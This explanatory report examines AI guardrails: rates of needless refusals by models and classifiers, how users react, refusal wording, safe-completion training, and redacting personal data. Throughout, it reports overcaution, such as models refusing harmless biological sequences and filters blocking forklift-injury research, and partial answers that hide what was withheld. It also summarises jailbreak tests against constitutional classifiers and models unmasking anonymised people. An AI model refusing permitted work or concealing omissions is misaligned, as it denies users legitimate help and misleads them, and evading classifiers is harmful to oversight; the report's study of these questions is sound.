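Models with similar refusal totals can also differ widely in how many harmless inputs they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, of which 100 stood in for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 sequences, 37 of them harmless, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, 18 of them harmless. Refusing the toxin stand-ins was also a failure, because the task was to identify dangerous sequences and a refusal left the screening system without a verdict.

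Figures from real traffic are usually much lower. The best documented come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with the first version in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant.

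The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also tested the classifiers on chemistry exam questions. They wrongly blocked 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the mistakes seem to be partly due to small classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

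| System | Rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 real conversations |
| First version | 1.50% false positives | MMLU chemistry questions |
| First version | 26.05% false positives | GPQA chemistry questions |
| Earlier design, as retested in 2026 | 0.073% refused | Real traffic |
| Later production version | 0.050% refused | One month of real traffic |

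The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the system recorded which queries it would have refused but didn't refuse them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on "harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones the system caught correctly. Needless refusals are therefore at most 0.05% of traffic. The drop is only about 32% when measured against the 0.073% for the earlier design as retested.

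At a rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 outputs a day would needlessly block at most 500 of them, instead of 9,990. But these classifiers cover only one family of harms, and each additional category adds more errors.

A benchmark rate of 26% and a traffic rate of 0.38% can both be right for the same system, because benchmarks and traffic contain very different mixes of questions. If 1% of conversations contained questions as difficult as GPQA's, a 26% error rate on them would account for 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points. Two samples of ordinary conversation can also give different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

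Mistaken refusals are also easier to count on a benchmark, because its makers have already judged every prompt harmless and any refusal is therefore a mistake. On live traffic, someone would have to read the blocked conversations to identify the mistakes. Traffic figures also miss people who have learned that a subject is off limits and stopped asking. An operator can use the traffic rate to estimate the total number of blocks, and a specialist benchmark to find out which users will run into them.

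An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users of Claude Fable 5 might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to meet new threats. Biology-related rerouting later fell by about 85%, but this is a relative figure, so biologists can't tell from it how often blocks still happen. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had apologised for a safeguard on frontier language model development and decided to make it visible to users. Hidden safeguards make false positives harder to count because users can't report a mistaken intervention they don't know about.

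### What refusals cost an operator

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where people give two models the same prompt and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest, which was 88% accurate on a test set.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests and lost or tied the rest. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Users were more forgiving of refusals where the model lacked the ability or information to answer, such as access to current prices, and these won 16%. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points after controlling for the models involved and features such as response length.

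OpenAI's moderation service did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the service had flagged the prompt, 7% when it had not, and 15% for illicit requests. Users seem to accept some refusals more readily than others, but even the most acceptable ones usually lost or tied.

These votes probably exaggerate how much users dislike a block in an ordinary chatbot, where they don't see another model's answer beside it. Arena users are also self-selected, and the votes don't record why someone preferred an answer. However, laboratory evidence also suggests that users dislike refusals. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up, which is a reason not to judge a policy by satisfaction alone.

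A user who votes against a model's refusal may still keep using that model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena data to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose. They fitted a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick, to both the decision to make a risky request and the choice between responses. Proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares, but refused more. Their strictness left room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing every model to follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market in favour of the proprietary ones.

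If a refused user gets the same text from another model, the operator has lost the user without preventing the harm. However, the study's market shares come from modeling choices on a comparison site, where users can switch freely. A customer with a subscription and months of saved conversations may be slower to leave.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people do after a refusal in ordinary chat. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Two conversations with Vicuna-13b, for example, opened with the same request for a gangster's speech. The user who was refused left, while the user who got an answer wrote again. Kireyev compared many such cases across 15 older models, including several versions of GPT-4, and adjusted statistically for the prompts' content and risk.

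In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, refusals clearly lowered the chance of another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. Some losses look much larger without the adjustment. For the model Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the response.

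An operator that counts further messages as engagement can mistake users' frustration or persistence for satisfaction. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals appeared to increase the number of further messages, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decrease. Most of the follow-ups that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request.

The losses also depended on the users. For GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points on general traffic and 2.9 points on a sample with more risky prompts. Kireyev therefore recommends that operators apply the method to their own logs, which would measure part of the loss from a needless block. Labelling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The method works poorly for very strict systems because it requires similar prompts that are sometimes answered. It also measures only whether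 users send another message, not whether they cancel subscriptions, and the data come from English conversations on research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers.

All three analyses of user choices deal mainly with refusals by the models themselves, so their numbers don't directly measure reactions to a guardrail's blocks. The reactions should be similar, since a block may look the same to the user. The analyses also leave out anyone the answer might have harmed.

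### Who gets the needless blocks

A low average rate can still mean constant trouble for a few people. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a forensic engineering firm whose AI assistant failed when staff searched for forklift accidents. The violence filter reacted to factual descriptions of injuries like those in court records and insurance claims. A forum moderator replied that this was expected behaviour and that the firm would need special approval to reduce filtering below the minimum.

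The firm had set every category to "LOW", the strictest configuration according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, so it may have tightened the filter while trying to loosen it. Neither the customer nor the moderator raised this. A single complaint gives no error rate, but hospitals, police forces and insurers also have to write about injuries and could easily have the same problem.

Error rates can also differ by language. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages, and warned in 2024 that quality might vary in others. The list doesn't distinguish dialects, so a good result for English doesn't show that the filter works equally well on Nigerian or Jamaican English. Microsoft advises customers to test the filters themselves.

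The evidence on identity is more encouraging but indirect. *No for Some, Yes for Others* tested 16 models with 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability. The persona affected refusals less in more capable models, while the choice of model significantly affected false refusals, especially in tasks with sensitive content. But a persona is an instruction added to a prompt, whereas a real person's background may show in spelling, vocabulary and choice of subject throughout a conversation, and a filter could react to any of these.

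Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that AI companies consistently moderated their chat websites more strictly than their programming interfaces. Members of the public may therefore be blocked needlessly more often than developers who send the same requests.

An operator can look for such differences by comparing false positive rates between groups of users, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose the rate is 1% for one group and 2% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the operator would need about 2,300 harmless outputs from each group. A test with 100 from each would probably miss it.

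### The case for blocking anyway

Blocking is the only action on a whole answer that prevents harm without relying on the user or a reviewer. Redaction does the same, but only for the words it removes. A warning works only if the user reads it and cares, and flagging and holding both need a reviewer. Blocking has the greatest advantage when the user wants the harmful text, because someone looking for help with a weapon has no reason to obey a warning and can use a flagged answer before a reviewer sees it.

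Blocking can also stop a large share of deliberate misuse. In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the same model with the first constitutional classifiers. But in a public challenge launched alongside these results, four participants got past the classifiers on all eight test questions. The later version did better, with one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These tests measure whether a model produced dangerous text, not whether anyone would have used it or could have found it elsewhere.

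The case for blocking is strongest when the check finishes before the text appears, because an asynchronous filter may show the user the passage it was meant to stop. Blocking also depends on the check running. When Microsoft's filter fails, the text goes through unchecked, with only an error message that the application has to look for. For harms that justify a block regardless of the inconvenience, an operator should buffer the text and withhold anything the filter hasn't checked. Where a brief exposure would do little damage, speed may matter more than checking the text first. Microsoft recommends its buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests its asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

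## What to tell a user whose answer is withheld

An operator who withholds an answer still has to show the user a message in its place. The wording can't undo a needless block, but it affects how frustrated the user is and whether they know where else to look for help.

The question "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" might come from someone rescuing family photos or from someone spying on a partner. A bare refusal might be "I can't help with that." A refusal with a reason adds that the answer might expose another person's private messages. A redirection declines and offers related help, such as advice on backing up a phone. A partial answer explains in general terms what happens to deleted messages but leaves out the steps for recovering them.

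A guardrail can send a stored refusal or redirection, with a different message for each category of harm, but it can't write a partial answer. To provide one, the operator has to send the request back to the model with instructions to leave out certain details, then check the new answer too.

### How people rate each kind of reply

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial: brief with no justification, factual, diverting and opinionated. One of its two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that policy restricts. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

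In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar set of replies and added partial answers. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. Before each exchange, they read a question and an assigned motive for asking it. For a question about making fire without matches, the harmless motive was a camping trip and the malicious one was destroying evidence of a crime. Every participant saw four full answers and one of each kind of refusal. For some participants, the chatbot answered when the motive was harmless and refused when it was malicious, and for the rest it did the opposite.

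The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's estimates, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Seemed transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

A bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, and a partial answer lowered it by 1.41, about 41% as much. The ratio for frustration was almost the same. Users were about equally satisfied when the chatbot gave a reason and when it redirected them, though giving a reason made it seem more transparent. Both were better than a bare refusal, and one message can easily include both, so an operator has little need to choose between them.

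A better message can also lower the probability of harm at which blocking is worthwhile. In the worked example on thresholds, a needless block carried a penalty of 15 points, and blocking became worthwhile when the probability of harm reached 33.3%. Adding a reason recovered about 22% of the satisfaction lost to a bare refusal. If the whole penalty fell in the same proportion, to about 11.7 points, blocking would become worthwhile at about 24%. That probably overstates the message's benefit, because a user who needed the answer still doesn't have it.

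### What the motives changed

The assigned motive alone explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. How closely the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most, but I would be careful with that result.

 Participants gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone who likes a reply will probably also say that it met expectations.

Zheng and colleagues' coefficients imply that, for most kinds of refusal, participants with a harmless motive reacted more negatively than those with a malicious one, although the study concludes the opposite. Their regression estimates the effect of a guardrail mistake separately, at −0.80 points of satisfaction. In this experiment, refusing a harmless user was always a mistake and refusing a malicious user never was, so comparing the two groups requires adding that effect to the harmless users' results. The next table does this, and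 its two columns average out to the study's overall estimates.

| Reply | Satisfaction lost, harmless motive | Satisfaction lost, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Redirection | 3.01 | 2.47 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.16 | 2.21 |
| Bare refusal | 3.94 | 2.95 |

Participants playing a malicious user also rated a bare refusal about two-thirds of a point higher than those playing a harmless user. This makes sense, since someone told to play a user planning identity theft has less reason to feel wronged by a refusal. The two groups rated partial answers almost the same.

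Even in the malicious role, people preferred a full answer over any kind of refusal. An operator that adjusted its policy to maximise satisfaction would therefore answer everybody, so satisfaction can't measure safety, but it can help an operator choose between equally safe messages.

The preference for full answers is less alarming than it sounds, because participants were choosing useful answers to ordinary questions. The questions included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the researchers screened every reply for harmful content, so the study can't show how people would feel about a partial answer on a dangerous subject. Participants were also role-playing, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. Each exchange was a single question with a prewritten reply, whereas a real user can argue, rephrase or leave.

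### When giving a reason helps

Real users may also get several refusals in a row. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw two or four, and some of these groups were given a reason. The reason was either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that its information conflicted.

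Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when people saw two refusals. When they saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even 1.91 is low, and people who saw two explained refusals were slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than people who saw none (3.21 against 3.38).

The refusals did little damage to the AI's reputation, since participants' overall evaluations of it didn't differ significantly between the five groups. But refusing didn't increase trust either. Participants rated the AI's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so an operator shouldn't expect users to see a block as a sign of careful engineering.

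These refusals made up 11% or 22% of the replies, far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's later classifiers refused. Most users of a general chatbot would rarely see a refusal, so a reason is probably worth adding for them. The forensic engineers whose assistant kept stopping at descriptions of injuries met refusals more often. Better wording is unlikely to help them much, and the operator would do better to fix the filter.

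The reasons given in the experiment were about missing knowledge, so they did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A safety reason can easily sound like an accusation. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the stakes of the exchange despite opening with an apology. In the invented service described earlier, more than nine detections in ten were wrong, so a message hinting at bad intentions would insult about ten innocent users for every harmful answer it replaced.

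A safer message states that an automatic check stopped the answer, names the general category, and states that the check can be wrong. It should also give the user a way to report a mistake. The operator has good reason to leave out the score and the exact words that triggered the check, because someone trying to evade the check could use them to test new phrasings.

### Partial answers that hide what is missing

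In the first table, participants rated partial answers at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, even though Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as deliberately vague, with no statement of refusal, and describe it as creating an illusion of compliance. Participants did notice some difference. They rated partial answers 1.34 points less compliant than full ones, and bare refusals 4.18 points less compliant. But they still thought the chatbot was fairly open about what it chose to disclose.

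Telling users that something was withheld matters because they may otherwise take a partial answer for the whole one. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous together and gets a vague reply may act on it, whereas a user who gets a bare refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. An unstated omission also makes over-blocking harder to measure, as any hidden safeguard does, and the reply may look like any other answer in the operator's records.

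The alternative is to give a partial answer and tell the user what it omits. For example, a model could explain how a reaction works and then say that it has left out quantities and procedures. This also tells a malicious user what is missing, but someone looking for a recipe would notice its absence anyway. Disclosing the omission might reduce the satisfaction that partial answers gained in the experiment. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the same partial answer with and without such a statement, so the size of this effect is unknown. An operator could run the comparison on its own users at little expense.

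Models may not give partial answers of either kind unless someone trains or instructs them to. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models used partial answers less often than other refusals. Reward models, which score possible answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest.

### Training a model to answer the safe part

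*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what its training rewards, a method it used for GPT-5. The older model o3 had learned to judge whether a request seemed malicious. When a user asked for the electrical specifications to ignite a firework compound from a distance, o3 answered in full if the request read like an engineering problem, but refused if the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

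Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns three ways to respond: answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a short reason and some alternatives. In the next stage, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the training reward is their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

The reward is helpfulness (*h*) multiplied by safety (*s*). With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 earns 0, a bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. If the general answer includes a little too much detail, *h* might rise to 0.8 but *s* fall to 0.5, which lowers the reward to 0.4. The model therefore gains by being as useful as it can while staying safe. If a user states a clear intention to do harm,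 the model should refuse under the policy, even when the general information would otherwise be acceptable.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they had safe-completion training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. The training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Overall safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same, though it got slightly worse in one category, requests for help with wrongdoing.

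Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

The human ratings are more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
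|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are better evidence for the training method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. They suggest that partial answers and constructive refusals can be more helpful without being less safe. Outputs still need checking, since reviewers judged one answer in ten unsafe even with this method. However, on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

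GPT-5's reply to the firework question is a good example of an honest partial answer. GPT-5 first declines to give currents, battery types and wire lengths, then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offers a checklist of questions for suppliers. Its training rewards transparent refusals, but the training's definition of a partial answer doesn't require the model to state what it has left out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method with a stricter aim. It adjusts a model's internal activity as the model answers, to keep the refusal explicit while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

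### Limits that ignore the user's reasons

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a form of partial answer that OpenAI announced for all users in October 2026. ChatGPT will go into less depth on past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even on points anyone can look up online. It won't reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, or how to recognise warning signs. For teenagers, ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless.

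The limits on answers about past attacks apply whatever reason the user gives. This avoids the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in o3, because a better cover story won't produce a fuller answer. But historians and reporters get the reduced answer too. They can find the details in other records, but only if they know that ChatGPT has left something out, so it would be particularly useful for ChatGPT to say so clearly. Because the details are available elsewhere, the policy can prevent less harm, though a chatbot that gathers and organises them may still save an attacker some work.

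### People in distress

An abrupt refusal that annoys someone researching locks may do more damage to someone who has just described wanting to die. Ni and Yang (2025) call such a refusal secondary harm in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They argue that people who confide in a chatbot come to feel safe with it. When a safety rule suddenly replaces its sympathetic replies with a scripted line, those people may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to look for help elsewhere.

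Ni and Yang make a conceptual argument that draws on attachment theory and research into broken trust between therapists and clients. They illustrate the problem with users' reports, including an anonymised social media post. They describe their argument as a framework, not an established causal claim. They propose a gradual transition in which the chatbot explains its limits early, acknowledges what the person feels, says in plain language that a safety rule applies, and offers two to four choices about what to do next. They want randomised trials, partly because the extra steps might prolong a dangerous conversation.

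There is little data on how people experience these refusals. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 US mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal while seeking support. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

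Most of the examples came from negative reports in the news and on Reddit, which if anything should have pushed the ratings down, so the survey doesn't support a claim that refusals usually harm distressed people. But refusals could easily do severe harm to a few people without showing up in an average from 53 volunteers, and the survey collected opinions about examples rather than measuring changes in anyone's health.

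In the interviews, one man felt he was losing a friend when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, but later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help. Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He would have preferred that it ask what he meant. A model can easily do that, unlike a guardrail that sends a stored message. A third interviewee turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, so a refusal doesn't necessarily end the conversation the operator was worried about.

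One woman who relied on the chatbot for support found soft refusals gentler at first, but came to prefer blunt ones because she could tell when a rule had stopped the conversation. She said the change was "camouflaged" in the soft ones, which is the same honesty problem. Partial answers may be popular in a single exchange but still reduce trust over months of use.

Interviewees wanted refusals to be explained as a limit of the system, not as the user's fault. The same woman liked how the companion app Replika said it was still learning to talk about a topic. That wording is kind, but it would be misleading if the company had decided never to allow the topic. An operator can be both kind and truthful by saying that the chatbot can't discuss the subject safely, that this is a limit of the system, and that the person did nothing wrong by raising it. The professionals generally also wanted a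 referral to human care, although one warned that a crisis number alone might feel as if the AI were hanging up.

OpenAI has extended safe completion to conversations in which signs of suicide, self-harm or violence build up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training ChatGPT to calm the exchange, withhold harmful details and guide the person towards support. In tests of long, difficult conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still responds badly. The tests measured whether ChatGPT gave the intended reply, not whether people felt or fared better afterwards.

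The October 2026 changes include a much blunter response. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Ending the chat prevents further harmful answers in it, but it is also the kind of sudden ending that worries Ni and Yang, and some of the people affected may be in distress. Others will be novelists or people venting, because any automatic check for something so rare will make mistakes. The user can't reply to the operator's last message, so it has to include the reason for ending the chat, a way to contest the decision and somewhere to find human help.

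## Redacting: what masking protects and what it destroys

Redaction works well when the harmful words can be removed without reducing the value of the rest, as with a stranger's phone number in an otherwise useful answer. Most redaction failures come from text where harmful and valuable content are mixed.

### From a span to a label

Redaction software first finds the span, the exact run of characters to remove. It then classifies the span as a name, a date or some other kind of detail, and deletes or replaces it. OpenAI (2026) describes the first two steps in the model card for Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data. The model marks each token as the beginning, middle or end of a personal detail, or as ordinary text. It sorts the details into eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such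 as passwords. The operator chooses what replaces them.

| Replacement | "Daniel Reed, born 14 June 1984" becomes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | ", born" | Only the surrounding words |
| Plain marker | "[REDACTED], born [REDACTED]" | The fact that something is missing |
| Typed label | "{NAME}, born {DATE}" | The kind of detail |
| Numbered label | "{NAME_1}, born {DATE_1}" | The kind of detail, and which mentions belong together |
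| Realistic pseudonym | "Thomas Hall, born 2 May 1981" | The same, in text that reads normally |
| Generalisation | "a man aged 40 to 49" | An approximate value |

The tags in AWS Bedrock are typed labels. An operator that uses numbered labels or pseudonyms can restore the original details later if it keeps a key that matches each replacement to its original, but it then has to protect the key.

Suppose a clinic's assistant writes: "Daniel Reed had a seizure on 9 March. Priya Shah doubled his lamotrigine to 100 mg on 3 March." With typed labels, this becomes "{NAME} had a seizure on {DATE}. {NAME} doubled his lamotrigine to 100 mg on {DATE}." A reader could easily conclude that the patient had doubled his own dose. Masking the dates also hides that the seizure came six days after the increase, which means the higher dose may not be working. Without them, the seizure could equally be the reason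 for the increase.

Numbered labels show that {NAME_1} had the seizure and {NAME_2} changed the dose. They don't restore the order of the dates or the interval between them, and they may mislead readers about the order if the software numbers dates as they appear, because the later event then becomes {DATE_1}. Writing "day 7" and "day 1" would keep both without revealing the calendar dates. The dose has to stay because it identifies nobody and the next doctor needs it.

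Labels can also include a person's role. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a tool that redacts police reports in California, where prosecutors must make their initial charging decisions without seeing names or mentions of race. The tool uses labels such as [Victim 3] and keeps them the same across all the documents in a case. The redaction is less careful in the sample email from OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter. The filter replaces both the sender and the recipient with [PRIVATE_PERSON] and masks a product's launch date, which the email was mainly meant to confirm.

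### How much accuracy masking costs

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without masking. They also compared masking methods on one model, GPT-4o mini. The table shows its scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over long texts.

| Text given to the model | Score |
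|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 |
| Numbered labels | 0.70 |
| Category labels without numbers | 0.58 |
| Plain redaction | 0.52 |

Numbered labels lower the scores very little here. The paper's main results give 0.70 for both the original and the numbered text. The scoring method may explain part of the larger losses, because the researchers put the original names back into the model's answers before scoring them. They could do this with "{NAME_1}", but "[REDACTED]" might stand for anyone.

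On RGB, a test of answering questions from supplied documents, scores fell sharply even with numbered labels. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models lost between 22 and 44 points. The number of masked details doesn't explain the loss, since MuSR questions contained nearly as many as RGB questions. A likely explanation is that names in a story are interchangeable, whereas the answer to a question about a real company or city often depends on which one it is.

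Masking numbers can reverse a model's conclusion. One question gave the euro's price as $1.36 one day and $1.40 the next, and the model correctly answered that the euro had risen. When labels replaced both amounts, it answered that the euro had fallen. Telling the model that the text was masked made no consistent difference.

These tests masked the model's input rather than its output, so they are most relevant when another model reads an operator's redacted answer, as may happen in a chain of agents or an automated review of logs. The models tested are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily handle masking better, since the stronger models in the study lost more on average, 6.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B against 2.3 for the weakest.

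Realistic pseudonyms avoid some of the awkwardness of labels, such as a letter that begins "Dear [PERSON]". *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared the two on about 1,100 queries. Pseudonyms scored 94.85% on a measure of similarity in meaning, and labels scored 81.59%. The measure reflects how the text reads but doesn't check whether the answers were right. For example, a false address in a request for nearby restaurants produces a fluent answer about the wrong neighbourhood. For such requests, Jathanna's system changes the house number by between two and eight and keeps the street the same.

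Masking can occasionally improve answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's support assistant that drew on old tickets. After typed labels replaced the identifiers in those tickets, the assistant stopped copying previous applicants' details, such as project codes, into new answers. It produced templates with blanks to fill in instead, which were more useful for a support desk.

### Missed details and needless masks

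Fixed patterns find details with a regular format, such as card numbers, but can't recognise an unfamiliar name. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), patterns alone caught 88.9% of the personal data in a sample task with résumés and missed every name that wasn't already on the software's list. Adding a small language-processing model raised this to 100% and took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for the main model's answer, so speed is rarely a reason to use patterns alone.

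OpenAI's Privacy Filter does worse on less tidy text. OpenAI reports that it caught 98% of the personal details in a large synthetic test set and that 94% of its detections were correct. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tried it on 32 test sets. On synthetic medical text, it caught 82% of the details, but only 32% of its detections were correct. On English financial text, it caught only 49% of the details, and 64% of its detections were correct. On a measure that combines missed details and false detections, it scored 0.40 for people's names in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

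Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it matched the labelled span exactly, so a mask that also covered a neighbouring comma was an error. The filter probably does somewhat better in practice. But *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark in 25 languages, gives credit for partial overlap, and the best model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still scored only 0.636.

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined what needless masking removes from clinical notes. A computer scientist and a physician reviewed six samples of 500 wrong removals, three from each of two collections of notes, each sample made by a different tool. Depending on the sample, between 14 and 444 of the 500 removals had changed something clinically relevant, and physicians rated most of these changes as serious. The language model Llama 3.3, the best tool on a set of referral letters, caught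 99% of the personal data, but its error rates imply roughly two clinically relevant removals per letter. Nothing in the notes marked which removals mattered, so a doctor would have to check everything.

The more values a document contains, the more likely a masking tool is to miss at least one. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested tools on 1,000 synthetic documents in British English, each with about 26 values to hide. The best existing tool left at least one value fully visible in 58% of documents, Microsoft's Presidio in 61% and Privacy Filter in 81%. Privacy Filter has no category for organisations, and excluding them lowers its figure to 33%. A tool that misses 2% of values, independently of one another, will leave something visible in about 41% of documents with 26 values. To keep that figure below 2%, it could miss only about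 one value in 1,300. Beskorovainyi's own tool left a value visible in only 0.2% of documents, but he had developed it on documents from the same generator.

Results were similar on real police reports. Walia and colleagues found that Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of 1,067 narratives, and Privacy Filter in 66.6%. Their own tool, which uses a large language model with detailed instructions for the task, missed at least one in 2.1%. They had corrected those instructions using errors from the same reports, so its error rate on new reports would probably be a little higher. The gap is still large enough to suggest that an operator should adapt a redaction tool to its own kind of text before relying on it.

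Some apparent redaction errors are disagreements about what is private. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory may be sensitive in a medical record. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people redacted documents. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the details it treats as always sensitive, but for only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. An operator has to decide in its policy how to treat such details, because a better detector won't resolve the disagreement.

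### Identifying people from what is left

Even a perfect detector of names and identifying numbers would leave clues to a person's identity. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. A typical filter would mask none of those details, but together they may describe only one person.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well AI models exploit such clues. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described, and removed the names. They then told models, most with web search, to identify the interviewee. The five best set-ups got 47% to 48% right. Wen and Li also compared further ways of hiding the person, using 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved.

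| Further change to the text | Interviews identified, average of 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

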